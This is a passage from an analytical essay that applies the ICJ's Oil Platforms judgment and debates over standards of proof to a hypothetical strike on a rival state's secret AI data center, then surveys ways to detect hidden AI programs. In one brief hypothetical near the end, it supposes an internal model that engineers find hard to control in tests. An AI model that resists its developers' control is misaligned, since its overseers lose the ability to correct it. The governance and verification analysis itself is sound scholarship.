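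The Americans also had to show that the platforms were military targets. They had an unusual advantage because they had searched the Reshadat complex and taken documents away before blowing it up. They said the documents proved that Iran had used the platforms to track the *Sea Isle City* in August 1987, two months before the missile hit it. They also produced papers from the *Iran Ajr*, expert analysis and witness reports to show that Iran used the platforms to pass on intelligence and as bases for helicopters and small boats. Iran replied that it kept a few military personnel there to defend against Iraqi attacks, and that the Americans had mistranslated the papers and read them out of context. The Court said it was "not sufficiently convinced" by the American account. It had no comparable evidence for Salman and Nasr, where the attackers had failed to board the platforms with the control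 centers.

### Gravity and necessity

The Court asked whether the missile strike and the other incidents of 1987 would have amounted to an armed attack on the United States if Iran had been responsible for all of them. It decided that they would not, even taken together. A missile launched from more than 100 kilometers away could not have been aimed at the *Sea Isle City* in particular, only at some target in Kuwaiti waters. One of the mined ships was American-owned but did not fly the American flag. Nobody had shown that the other mines were meant for American vessels, and the Court found no persuasive evidence that Iranians had fired on the helicopters.

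The Court wanted evidence that the United States was the target, which makes intent part of what counts as an attack. An injured country may feel it is enough that a state scattering mines in a shipping lane knows it will hit somebody.

The Court was more cautious about the *Samuel B. Roberts*. It accepted that the mining of a single warship might be enough to justify self-defense, and it never said that this attack would have been insufficient if Iran had laid the mine. The United States' case was weakest on whether Iran was responsible.

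The United States had argued that a state acting in good faith to protect its security deserves "a measure of discretion". The Court answered that the requirement of necessity in self-defense is "strict and objective", with no room for discretion. Before attacking, the Americans had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines and attacks on neutral shipping, but the Court found no evidence that they had complained about military activity on the platforms. That made it hard to believe that they had thought it necessary to attack the platforms. The "target of opportunity" remark also weakened their case, since they had not identified that platform as a military target beforehand.

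The Court said that the first operation might have been proportionate if it had been a necessary response to an armed attack. It found the second disproportionate regardless, because damage to one ship, with no deaths, could not justify an operation on the scale of Praying Mantis.

### What the judges and critics disputed

Higgins voted with the majority but thought it had handled the evidence badly. The Court said who had the burden of proof but not how strong the proof had to be. It found the evidence "insufficient", she wrote, without explaining what would have sufficed. She also couldn't tell whether the Court rejected indirect evidence in principle or only found this evidence too weak. Its earlier decisions gave little guidance beyond a general agreement that graver charges need more convincing proof.

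Judge Higgins objected most to the Court's handling of the mine evidence. By her count, the Court spent fifteen paragraphs on the confused evidence about the missile but only one on the evidence about mines, which was just as voluminous, pointed in only one direction and was "on any test rather weighty". The evidence about the platforms got even less attention. It included direct evidence and hearsay, from both neutral and partisan sources, and the Court did not try to distinguish between them. She said she was criticizing the Court's method and took no position on whether its factual conclusions were right.

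This seems to me the most damaging criticism of the judgment.

The judgment shows that matching serial numbers were not enough, but not whether one captured sailor or one intercepted order would have made the evidence sufficient.

*Separate Opinion of Judge Owada* raises the concern that the two sides had unequal access to the facts. The United States admitted its attacks, so Iran had almost nothing to prove, while the United States had to prove what Iran had done in secret or be found in the wrong. Iraq's absence from the case added to the difficulty, because Iraq was a suspect in nearly every incident. Owada agreed that the United States had not met its burden. But he wanted the Court to use its own powers to investigate the facts further, and he recalled that in *Corfu Channel* the Court had allowed more room for inference when the evidence lay in territory under the other state's exclusive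 control.

Simma (2003), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Simma*, worried instead that the Court had been too timid about the law. It said that the attacks were not self-defense but did not say outright that they broke the UN Charter's ban on force. He thought this was a bad time for restraint because the limits on force were under great stress. He also believed that a state may use limited force against attacks too small to count as armed attacks, provided that it acts immediately and against the specific source of the harm. He thought the platforms were too remote from the missile and the mine to qualify. He found plausible military reasons in the American documents for choosing the platforms, but none of the reasoning that a lawyer would expect behind an act of self-defense. He suspected that the United States had wanted to teach Iran a lesson.

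Others thought the Court should not have addressed self-defense. In his separate opinion, Judge Kooijmans (2003) held that the only issue was whether the United States had broken the treaty's promise of free commerce. Green similarly objects that the Court examined an excuse for breaking the treaty before asking whether anyone had broken it, and then found that nobody had. He doubts that the Court had jurisdiction to approach the case this way and considers its treatment of self-defense inadequate.

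The Court's judgment can reasonably be defended. Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado, in *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003*, argue that there is one objective test of necessity for using force, and that two countries can't relax it in a trade treaty. They also think a narrow reading of "armed attack" helps prevent abuse. Judge Koroma maintained in a short declaration that the Court had considered the facts carefully. The American case also failed on several separate grounds. Even if the Court had accepted that Iran laid the mine, it would still have found the attacks on Salman and Nasr unnecessary and disproportionate. The missing standard of proof therefore probably didn't change the result, but it makes the judgment much less useful to anyone preparing the next case.

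### Similar evidence about an AI program

If the government that bombed the secret data center had to defend itself before the same judges, it would offer satellite pictures of a very large cooling plant. Each side would hire an expert, and if the judges still couldn't see what the government said was there, they would give the pictures little weight.

A former engineer might do better, depending on what she had seen for herself. If she watched crates of chips arrive and heard a month later that an AI had broken into a foreign ministry's network, she would be in much the same position as the Kuwaiti officer, who saw a missile and then learned that a ship had been hit. The attacker should take her statement promptly, in her own language, and check that any translation matches it. Tests of the laboratory's earlier models would resemble the fragments of other missiles. They might show what its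 engineers were capable of, but not what they were building at the time of the attack. A president's boast that the country would rule the world through AI would probably carry no more weight than Khamenei's threat.

Chips have serial numbers too. Tracing a shipment to an army purchasing office would be good evidence of who had bought the chips but, by the Court's reasoning about the mine, might not prove who was using them.

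Most evidence about a secret program will be like this, with no single piece that settles the matter. The Court gave an overall verdict on the missile but did not explain how it had combined the pieces, which can greatly change the result. Suppose five pieces of evidence are each twice as likely to turn up if an accusation is true as if it is false. If they are independent, together they turn even odds into 32 to 1, or a probability of about 97 percent. If all five come from the same informant, the odds are only 2 to 1. The *Nicaragua* warning matters especially for secret programs because few people have access to them, and a dozen news stories and think-tank reports can all rest on a single leak.

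Under the ruling on necessity, judges would want to know whether the attacker had complained about the data center before bombing it. A complaint would reveal that the attacker knew about the site, and the rival might copy the model elsewhere or move the chips. If the attacker said nothing, judges might later infer that it hadn't considered the site so dangerous. A government could perhaps complain about the program without naming the building, but the United States had complained about mines without mentioning the platforms, and that did little to help its case.

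The attacker would also lose evidence by attacking. American sailors could search Reshadat before they destroyed it. But a missile fired at a data center from hundreds of kilometers away would destroy the servers that might have held the proof, and the rival would control whatever was left.

The comparison is limited mainly because the Court was asking who had carried out attacks that had already happened, such as a missile strike on a ship. A missile fragment or serial number cannot establish that a future attack would have come. Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado note that the Court considered only actual uses of force and never expressly answered the American argument that a state may act to remove continuing threats. To them, this seems to exclude anticipatory self-defense. They may be reading too much into the Court's silence, since the United States claimed to be responding to attacks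 it had already suffered.

The missile and the mine struck in waters where two countries were at war, so either country could have been responsible. A large data center stands on one state's territory, usually with that state's permission and electricity, which makes it easier to infer that the government knows about it. Owada's argument for more generous inference would therefore be stronger for a data center than it was in the Gulf. But it would mainly help prove who controls the building, and would help much less in proving what the AI inside could do or what anyone intended to do with it.

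The judgment would be a closer guide if an AI system had already attacked someone. If a cyberattack shut down a country's hospitals, investigators might find code resembling a rival's earlier tools, a threatening speech and many news reports blaming the rival. They would also have to consider whether a third country or a criminal group had stolen the rival's model and used it.

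## Choosing how much proof to require

Judge Higgins complained that the Court had rejected the American evidence in *Oil Platforms* without explaining how much would have been enough. Anyone judging the strike on the secret data center would need to know. With a high standard, a dangerous program will sometimes keep running because nobody could prove what it was, while with a low one, states will sometimes kill people in buildings that posed no threat. People who propose different standards disagree mainly about which of these mistakes is worse.

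### Conclusive proof

The Court has demanded the most proof for the gravest accusations. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), Britain accused Albania of laying the mines that had damaged British warships and killed sailors in the strait between Albania and Corfu. The Court said that a charge "of such exceptional gravity" required more certainty than Britain had offered. In 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's accusation that Serbia had committed genocide, it required "fully conclusive" evidence.

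Bills (2025), in *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*, shows that the standard varied even within the Bosnian case. The Court required fully conclusive evidence that Serbia had committed genocide, which Bosnia failed to supply. Bosnia also charged Serbia with failing to prevent genocide and punish those responsible. For these charges the Court required "a high level of certainty", and Bosnia won.

The argument for such a high standard is that a mistaken finding is hard to undo. It marks a whole country as guilty, or, if the finding is about a strike, it also excuses killings. But the judges in the Bosnian case were ruling on a war that had ended more than a decade earlier, and they could use a criminal tribunal's trial records. A government watching a data center has no comparable evidence. Nobody can conclusively prove a forecast, so judges who required conclusive proof that an attack was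 coming would in effect ban states from striking first.

Some lawyers want that ban. *The Myth of Preemptive Self-Defense* (O'Connell, 2002) defends the strict reading of Article 51, under which an attack must have begun before a state may use force in self-defense. On her view, even perfect proof that a rival was building a dangerous AI would not entitle a state to strike without the Security Council's approval. She argues openly from the text and history of the UN Charter, which is a better way to defend a ban than hiding it in a rule of evidence.

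The Court might not treat an accusation about AI as grave. Bills points out that the Court has never defined the term, and that its cases all involved alleged breaches of the most fundamental rules, such as the bans on aggression and genocide. Building a powerful AI breaks no such rule. Even a terrifying accusation might therefore not be "grave" in the Court's sense, although the attack it was meant to justify certainly would be.

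### Clear and convincing evidence

Green (2009), in *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, argues for a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. He thinks the first shouldn't be enough to let a state start fighting, and the second is unrealistic for a state that has to defend itself. He also wants the Court to announce the standard and apply it in every case of self-defense, because governments are the first judges of their own claims and an unclear rule makes it easier for them to abuse the right. He rejects the idea that the standard should vary with the size of the conflict, because judges always have to decide whether an armed attack occurred and who was responsible.

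Government statements lend this standard some support. According to research by O'Connell that Green cites, the United States claimed to have "compelling" or "convincing" evidence when it bombed Libya in 1986, Iraq in 1993, and Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998. O'Connell also praises what happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States established within days who was responsible but waited almost four weeks before bombing Afghanistan, and in the meantime Britain published evidence of al-Qaeda's ties to the country's rulers. Still, a government can easily call weak evidence convincing. The target in Sudan was a pharmaceutical factory, and many people have since doubted that it had anything to do with chemical weapons.

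The Court's own standard is harder to determine. Green infers from the Court's wording that it used something like clear and convincing evidence in both *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms*. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court called the mine evidence "highly suggestive" but still rejected it, so a balance of probabilities can't have been enough. Yet Green also finds one stray reference to "a balance of evidence" in that case.

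The pattern broke down in 2005, when the Court decided the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Uganda. Uganda had sent troops into the Congo and claimed self-defense, saying that the Congo was behind attacks by a rebel group called the Allied Democratic Forces. The Court rejected Uganda's evidence because it wasn't "weighty and convincing". But when the Congo blamed Uganda for another rebel group's attacks, the Court looked only for evidence to "suggest" that Uganda was responsible. For an airborne operation at Kitona, it seemed to ask which account was more likely. Green calls this illogical, since all three questions were about who had carried out an armed attack. He doesn't think the Court was biased, because the standard moved up and down for both countries, but he thinks it could fairly be called arbitrary.

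Bills is more forgiving. She agrees that the Court has never stated a formal standard for cases about force, and notes that its descriptions of the evidence in the Congo case range from "sufficient" and "persuasive" to "conclusive". But she sees a pattern in its decisions as a whole. The Court depends on states to accept its authority, so it is more cautious the more a finding would damage a state's interests or reputation. If she is right, an attacker should expect a demanding standard, because the Court would hesitate to find that a major power had been plotting a catastrophe.

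Both scholars infer the standard of proof from the adjectives judges use, as Green admits. When judges call evidence "convincing", they may mean only that it convinced them. The two scholars also disagree on the labels, since Bills describes the standard in *Oil Platforms* as "conclusive" evidence. A government can't plan around a rule that specialists read so differently.

Clear and convincing evidence seems the best standard for facts about the present, such as whether a program exists and who runs it. It works less well for a case with many parts. If it means being 75 percent sure, an attacker could meet it on each of the seven claims in its accusation and still have only about a 13 percent chance of being right about all of them, assuming the claims are independent. Judges who checked the claims one at a time could therefore approve a strike based on an accusation that was probably false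 in at least one part. They would also have to consider how likely all the claims were to be true together.

### Reasonable belief

The American, British and Australian government lawyers who asked for a "reasonable and objective basis" were thinking about the moment of decision. A minister has to act on the information available then, and it can seem unfair to blame her for not knowing what investigators discovered later. Some lawyers apply the same reasoning to Iraq. Wall's essay on the legality of the 2003 war quotes Malcolm Shaw, a professor of international law, who told a newspaper that on the intelligence and public knowledge of the time there was "a credible and reasonable argument" that the war was legal. When the same newspaper put the question to Christine Chinkin, another professor, she answered no.

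The weakness of this standard is that the target bears the whole risk of an honest mistake. If the attacker's analysts were careful, the strike could count as self-defense even if it killed forty staff at a data center that turned out to run an ordinary cloud service. The standard is also hard to reconcile with *Oil Platforms*, where the Court left no room for discretion about whether force was necessary. One compromise would be to treat reasonable belief as a partial excuse. The attacker would escape the harshest condemnation but would still have acted unlawfully and would owe compensation. That seems fairer than calling the strike self-defense.

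Waxman (2009), in *The Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons*, develops a stricter version for suspected nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He would keep Security Council authorization as the normal route, with a narrow exception when force is reasonably necessary by objective standards. Those standards would also apply to the evidence about weapons, so a government's sincere belief would not be enough. He rejects both the traditional view, that only the Council can authorize force unless a specific attack is imminent, and the "unilateralist" view, that each state has a broad right to pre-empt.

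Waxman (2012), in *Iran, Military Strikes, and the Limits of WMD Intelligence*, argues against requiring virtual certainty before using force, mainly because the evidence will rarely be clear. Waxman expects that in the hardest crises reasonable people will disagree about the intelligence and nobody will be able to settle the matter with much certainty. In 1962 the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, could show the Security Council photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. In 2003 Colin Powell had to argue there from circumstantial evidence about Iraq, and Waxman expects future cases to look more like Powell's. A rule that required virtual certainty would then almost never permit force. But Powell's case was wrong, so Waxman's example is also a good reason to be wary of relaxing the rule.

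He adds that having or seeking such weapons isn't enough to justify self-defense, because the other side's intent matters too. He acknowledges that any rule about evidence reflects a choice about which risks to accept. Requiring "reasonable" evidence therefore can't settle the dispute by itself. Someone who mainly fears a rival's superintelligence will find thin evidence reasonable sooner than someone who mainly fears war.

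### The "credible evidence" trigger

Only one of the proposals was written with AI in mind. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, hosts a draft treaty against developing superintelligence. *Article XII* would allow any member to take "Protective Actions" when there is "credible evidence" that somebody is developing superintelligence or intends to soon. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and destroying hardware by military force.

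The article doesn't define "credible evidence". In ordinary speech, the term means evidence a sensible person could believe, which may be no more than a prima facie case. One defector with a consistent story might be enough, even if three others contradicted her.

The best argument for such a low threshold is that the treaty's members would already have agreed that anyone developing superintelligence threatens everyone. The attacker would therefore only have to show that the forbidden work was going on or about to begin, without also establishing a hostile plan or a decisive military advantage. The draft also makes force a last resort. Except in emergencies, members would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.

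Its other safeguards have gaps. The attacker must publish a statement that explains the action's purpose, identifies the targets and sets the conditions for stopping, but the statement need not contain any evidence. An Executive Council reviews whether the action complied with the article, but only after the targets have been destroyed.

The article's most serious legal problem is that it also covers states that never joined the treaty. A treaty can't take away the rights of a country that hasn't accepted it, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter obligations prevail over those in other treaties. A member that bombed a non-member's data center would still have to show that it acted in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. Low thresholds of proof are easiest to defend among states that agreed to them in advance, but a state hiding an AI program may well have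 refused to sign.

### When the other state holds the evidence

A state that hides its AI program also hides most of the proof an attacker would need. It seems perverse that the state should benefit from hiding it well, and there are two common suggestions for easing the attacker's burden of proof.

In *Corfu Channel*, Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines that struck its ships, partly because Albania controlled the coast. The International Court of Justice refused to treat this control as proof of responsibility or to make Albania disprove the accusation. But it allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Naval experts established that the mines had been laid recently, and Albania was known to keep a close watch on the strait. The Court inferred that Albania must have known about them. Because Albania had failed in its duty to warn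 passing ships, it owed Britain compensation.

In this passage the Court accepted a different kind of evidence but still required certainty, because the inferences had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt". Green describes the passage as a drop from near certainty to a much lower standard within a page, which is probably a misreading. The Court also limited how Britain could gather evidence. It held that the British navy had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping Albanian waters for mines without permission, partly to collect proof.

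The more radical suggestion is to make a state that refuses inspection prove its innocence. Supporters of this rule can point out that the accused state knows the truth and can easily show it, while the accuser would have to break in to find it. Some domestic rules work this way. A driver stopped by the police is expected to produce a license, so the officer doesn't have to search the country's records to prove that the driver has none.

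The Court has been unwilling to go that far. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, Serbia withheld uncensored versions of its Supreme Defence Council's documents as military secrets, and Bosnia asked the Court to reverse the burden of proof. As Bills recounts, the Court declined and noted that Bosnia already had extensive evidence from the criminal tribunal. An attacker with no other source of evidence might have a better argument. But when Croatia, in its own genocide case against Serbia, asked the Court to draw conclusions from Serbia's failure to cooperate, the Court again declined to shift the burden.

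The two suggestions would affect an innocent but secretive state differently. Suppose the data center belonged to the rival's code-breaking agency and was doing work that no treaty forbids. Under the *Corfu Channel* approach, the attacker could infer from the guards and power lines that the government ran the site. It could not safely infer that the site was training a superintelligence, because a code-breaking center would have them too. The innocent state would win without revealing what the site did. If it had to prove its innocence, however, it would have to show foreigners which codes it was breaking or risk being bombed. It might also have to reveal the location of its most valuable computers to a country that had threatened to sabotage them.

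Even full cooperation might not be enough, because a state can let inspectors into one building but can't easily prove that there isn't another.

Refusing inspection is evidence that a program is dangerous, and its weight depends on how often states with harmless programs also refuse. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the program is dangerous. If 95 percent of states with dangerous programs would refuse inspection and 80 percent of those with harmless ones would too, a refusal should raise the estimate only to about 12 percent. Now suppose that the inspectors are trusted, can check what the chips are doing without seeing any secrets, and have already visited everyone else. If 95 percent of states with dangerous programs would still refuse but only 10 percent of those with harmless ones would, a refusal should raise the estimate to about 51 percent.

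So a fair inspection system would make a refusal to be inspected much more informative, without changing the burden of proof. States could also accept a duty to account for their AI programs, like the one the Security Council imposed on Iraq for its weapons. A country that had accepted this duty would have little reason to object when others enforced it. Without such a duty, judges can reasonably ask the accused only for some explanation, and they should give a bare denial less weight than a detailed account that others can check.

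### Whether greater danger needs less proof

The Court tends to require more proof for graver accusations. People who fear superintelligence often conclude the opposite, that a worse danger should require less proof before anyone acts. *Article XII*, for example, cites the "scale and speed" of the threat as a reason for pre-emptive action.

A family leaves the house when the smoke alarm goes off, even though the cause is nearly always burnt toast, because standing on the lawn for five minutes is a minor inconvenience and staying in a burning house might kill them. How much evidence they need depends on how bad each mistake would be.

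The same reasoning can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that the program will cause a disaster if nobody stops it, and *H* the harm that the disaster would do. Let *e* be the chance that a strike would prevent it. Finally, let *W* be the cost of striking, including the people killed and any war that follows. The world pays *W* whether or not the program was dangerous. It gets something in return only if the program was dangerous and the strike works, so the expected benefit is *p* × *e* × *H*. Striking is better than doing nothing when this is greater than *W*, which means when

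*p* > *W* / (*e* × *H*).

Suppose the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm and a strike has an even chance of preventing it. If the strike itself does 1 unit of harm, the threshold is 1 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 0.2 percent. If it does 100 units, the threshold is 20 percent. The table also includes a strike that does 500 units of harm and disasters that are ten and a hundred times worse.

| Harm averted (*H*) | Strike costs 1 | Strike costs 100 | Strike costs 500 |
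|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 20% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 2% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.002% | 0.2% | 1% |

The formula is correct as arithmetic, but it would make a dangerous legal rule, partly because the claimed stakes can outweigh the evidence. To move a fair-minded observer from 1 percent to 10 percent, an attacker needs evidence that is eleven times as likely to turn up if its accusation is true as if it is false. Gathering that evidence might take years of spying. But the attacker can lower the threshold by a factor of ten just by multiplying *H* by ten, and nobody can check the figure because the disaster hasn't happened. An advocate who counts all the people who might ever live can make *H* so large that almost any suspicion is enough. Rivals could also use the same calculation to justify bombing the attacker's own AI program.

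The possibility of nuclear war, by contrast, raises the threshold. If *H* is 1,000 and a strike has a 10 percent chance of starting a war as bad as the disaster itself, that risk adds 100 units to the strike's expected harm and raises the threshold from 0.2 percent to just over 20 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, the threshold reaches 100 percent, so the strike would not be worth it even if the attacker were certain that the program was dangerous. For a strike by the United States on China, or the reverse, the estimate of *W* may therefore matter more than anything spies could learn about the laboratory.

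By this reasoning, a country that can't retaliate would be open to attack on about a hundredth of the evidence needed against a nuclear power. States may behave this way, but the UN Charter is supposed to protect weak countries as well as strong ones.

The thresholds also permit many mistakes. Suppose a state carries out 100 strikes on programs that each have a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. If the estimates are accurate, 80 of the strikes hit harmless programs, and half of the other 20 fail. The ten successes avert 10,000 units of harm, which equals the harm caused by all 100 strikes. Even so, four in five of these borderline strikes would kill people whose program threatened nobody, and at a threshold of 0.2 percent the share would rise to 499 in 500.

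Somebody who cared only about the total might accept this if they assumed the estimates were accurate. But the government making the estimates also wants to strike, or at least wants its rival to lose. If such governments tend to report 20 percent when the true figure is 5 percent, only five of the 100 strikes hit dangerous programs, and the strikes do four times as much harm as they prevent. A legal standard has to work for governments that exaggerate or fool themselves, which is a good reason to set it well above the threshold the formula would give for an honest, well-informed government.

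The formula also compares striking only with doing nothing. Suppose that inspections or a negotiated pause would have a 40 percent chance of preventing the disaster and do almost no harm. A strike with a 50 percent chance adds only 10 percentage points. If the strike does 100 units of harm, the threshold rises from 20 percent to 100 percent. Comparing a strike with its alternatives is another form of the legal requirement of necessity. An attacker that has proved the danger may still be far from proving that it had to use force.

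High stakes are a good reason to investigate early and to act on weak evidence with measures that would do little harm if mistaken, but they are a much weaker reason to bomb. The disasters that seem to justify a low standard of proof are also the ones whose size and probability are hardest to check.

### Precaution at home and abroad

Some people would apply the precautionary principle here. Its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. For AI, the principle might support requiring licenses for large training runs before anyone has proved they are dangerous. It could even justify making a company show its model is safe before releasing it, much as drug companies have to test their products.

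A government that regulates a company has authority over it, and the company can usually appeal. If the regulator turns out to have been too cautious, the company has lost time and money, and the government can change the rule. None of this is true of an air strike on another country. The attacker has no general authority over its rival, which never agreed to be regulated by it and has no reason to. And nobody can reverse the decision for the people killed in the strike. A government's duty to prevent its own companies from endangering the world therefore doesn't imply a right to bomb companies in another country.

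Precaution also applies to the strike, because it could start a war between nuclear powers. Nobody can say with full scientific certainty whether it would, but the damage from such a war would be serious and irreversible, so a government that takes uncertain disasters seriously has to count this one too. On quite modest evidence, the government could still ask for an explanation, propose inspections or disconnect its own power grid from the internet, because little would be lost if its suspicions were wrong.

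## Gathering evidence about a hidden AI program

Under any standard of proof, analysts who suspect a hidden AI program have to show that a large computing site exists, then that it trains advanced models, and then that those models are dangerous. Each step is harder to prove than the one before. A good photograph can be strong evidence that the site exists, but it may not help show that the models are dangerous.

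Most published research on detection is about how states that had agreed by treaty to limit AI could check on one another, often with some help from the suspected state. A government building a case for force usually gets no such help, so many of these methods will probably work less well for it than the studies suggest. But the government may have spying tools that public researchers don't know about.

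### Finding the site

Large data centers are hard to hide from satellites because AI chips need so much cooling. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains how the research group Epoch AI catalogs them. Its analysts can estimate a site's capacity within fairly narrow margins by comparing pictures of the cooling equipment with building permits and hardware specifications.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s (Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of computing power). The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Large cooling towers look odd on a building that small, since only 3 percent of American commercial buildings with up to nine times that floor space have a cooling tower. The 10-megawatt figure rests on one open study, in which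 image-sorting software found every data center above that size in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can fully rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is actively hiding it, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that satellites could easily detect undeclared data centers. That is probably right for the biggest sites but too optimistic for the rest. Satellites are also poor at telling one kind of data center from another. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate satellite surveillance as highly feasible but doubt that it can distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones, which then used more than 80 percent of the industry's power. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues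 (2025) treat satellite surveillance only as a supplement to stronger methods. The Federation of American Scientists likewise calls it one additional layer of information in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

An electric utility can find much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. A utility can often notice a load that size by comparing the power it sends down each line with what its meters record. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at sites that each used roughly as much power as those 16 chips and their cooling. The provincial utility used this sort of comparison to locate them and eventually cut the theft by more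 than 80 percent.

Parshall describes a government that monitors its own grid and trusts its own meters. A foreign government, however, would have to steal the readings or get them from the state it suspects. The readings are also ambiguous. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, a steady load of 10 megawatts could equally come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and the United States alone has at least 137 such mines.

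Chips are easier to track than buildings in one respect, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced ones, and only three firms make the high-speed memory they need. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory. They add that engineers can increasingly spread one training run over several smaller sites, none of which would look alarming by itself.

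Public researchers have already traced most of the world's advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to their owners. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A hidden cluster would probably be smaller than that, because a million chips would fill many sites large enough for satellites to spot. Ownership records also may not show where the chips are.

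Financial records have similar limits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) listed financial intelligence and customs data on chips among the methods that a state can use alone. Payments can show that somebody is renting chips or hiring engineers, but they are probably most useful for showing who is in charge. If a defense ministry pays all the bills of a supposedly private cloud company, that is good evidence of state control, which satellites can't provide. Spending can also look implausible, as when an AI company claims to have used a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations. Baker and colleagues, who give that example, consider financial audits another supplement because people can forge the documents.

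### Working out what the chips are doing

A government that has found a large AI data center still doesn't know what happens inside. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* notes that companies may use the same site to experiment on models, train them and run them for customers. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may leave outsiders "in the dark about who uses it, and how much they use".

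Training an AI model and running a finished one use power in different patterns. Parshall reports that Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham found in October 2026 that an observer could tell the two apart at a facility's electricity meter. That would be valuable to an agency with access to the meter, but it would not show which model the engineers were training. Baker and colleagues consider such measurements too coarse to check rules about particular kinds of AI.

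Tracking researchers may reveal more about a hidden program than tracking electricity use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to the most advanced AI, few enough for governments to follow many of them. If dozens of prominent ones quit their jobs, stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town, a foreign intelligence service would want to know why. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. He was right, but he couldn't tell from the lack of papers how far they had got. Researchers also change jobs and stop publishing for commercial reasons, so an intelligence service watching for these signs would raise many false alarms.

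Automation will make this kind of evidence scarcer. Meta credited 529 people with its Llama 3 model, and Google credited 1,254 with the first Gemini. If AI systems do most of the research, a program can run with far fewer people. Scher expects this shift within several years and thinks that, once it is complete, a secret program will need only computing power. Baker and colleagues are slightly more hopeful for investigators, because somebody would still have to build the data center, maintain it and give the orders.

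Intercepted messages can reveal things that photographs can't. An order from a minister might show what the program is for, and an engineer's message might contain test results. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging service, would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects. Such a flaw is unlikely to be enough against a secret military program, whose staff may not have their phones with them. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) adds that Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones.

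Baker and colleagues think states could use intelligence of this kind soon and without the other side's consent, but are unsure how effective it would be. They warn that third parties would struggle to check it, which matters more for a public case than for a private decision. Messages also need interpreting, since an engineer who tells her boss that the new model is nearly superhuman may be reporting a result or asking for a bigger budget.

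Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, because only chips and data centers leave much of a physical trace and research needs relatively few chips. He cites a finding that about half of the technical innovations in two leading models came from work that used fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Testing ideas at full scale takes far more chips, so a program becomes easier to notice as it nears a large training run.

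### Judging whether the models are dangerous

Suppose an AI company keeps an internal model far more powerful than its public one. Its engineers have found the internal model hard to control in tests, and many doubt the company could release it safely.

A foreign government that photographed the company's data centers all year would have seen the same chillers and power lines whether the chips were serving last year's chatbot or running the internal model that frightened its makers. Testing the public model wouldn't have helped much either, because it was well behind the internal one. The government would probably have learned about the gap only from the company's people or their messages.

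Computing power is some evidence of capability. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses in which the computing used to train a model correlates at over 95 percent with its performance on standard tests. An observer who knows that a program has only a thousand chips can reasonably doubt that it leads the world. But the computing needed to reach a given capability falls as methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training becomes about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. A program could therefore become far more capable in the same building, without new construction or cabling. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, R1, that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals, and senior American officials said that it had surprised them.

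The danger of an AI program depends not only on the model's capability but also on what the engineers trained it to do, how well they can control it and what their government plans to do with it. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) argues that employees and contractors are likely to notice many of these risks before auditors, regulators or the public can. Scher compares 28 ways of verifying limits on AI research and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective against covert projects. He suggests rewards like those of the American securities regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Asylum for an informant's family might also help.

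Programs that offer informants rewards and asylum are simple to set up, but Baker and colleagues caution that their success depends on how many people are involved in the hidden project and how loyal they are. The offers also give people a reason to exaggerate. An honest informant may know only her own part of the project, and someone who maintains the cooling system can say little about what the model does. Even well-placed insiders can disagree about whether a model's problems are fixable or training should stop.

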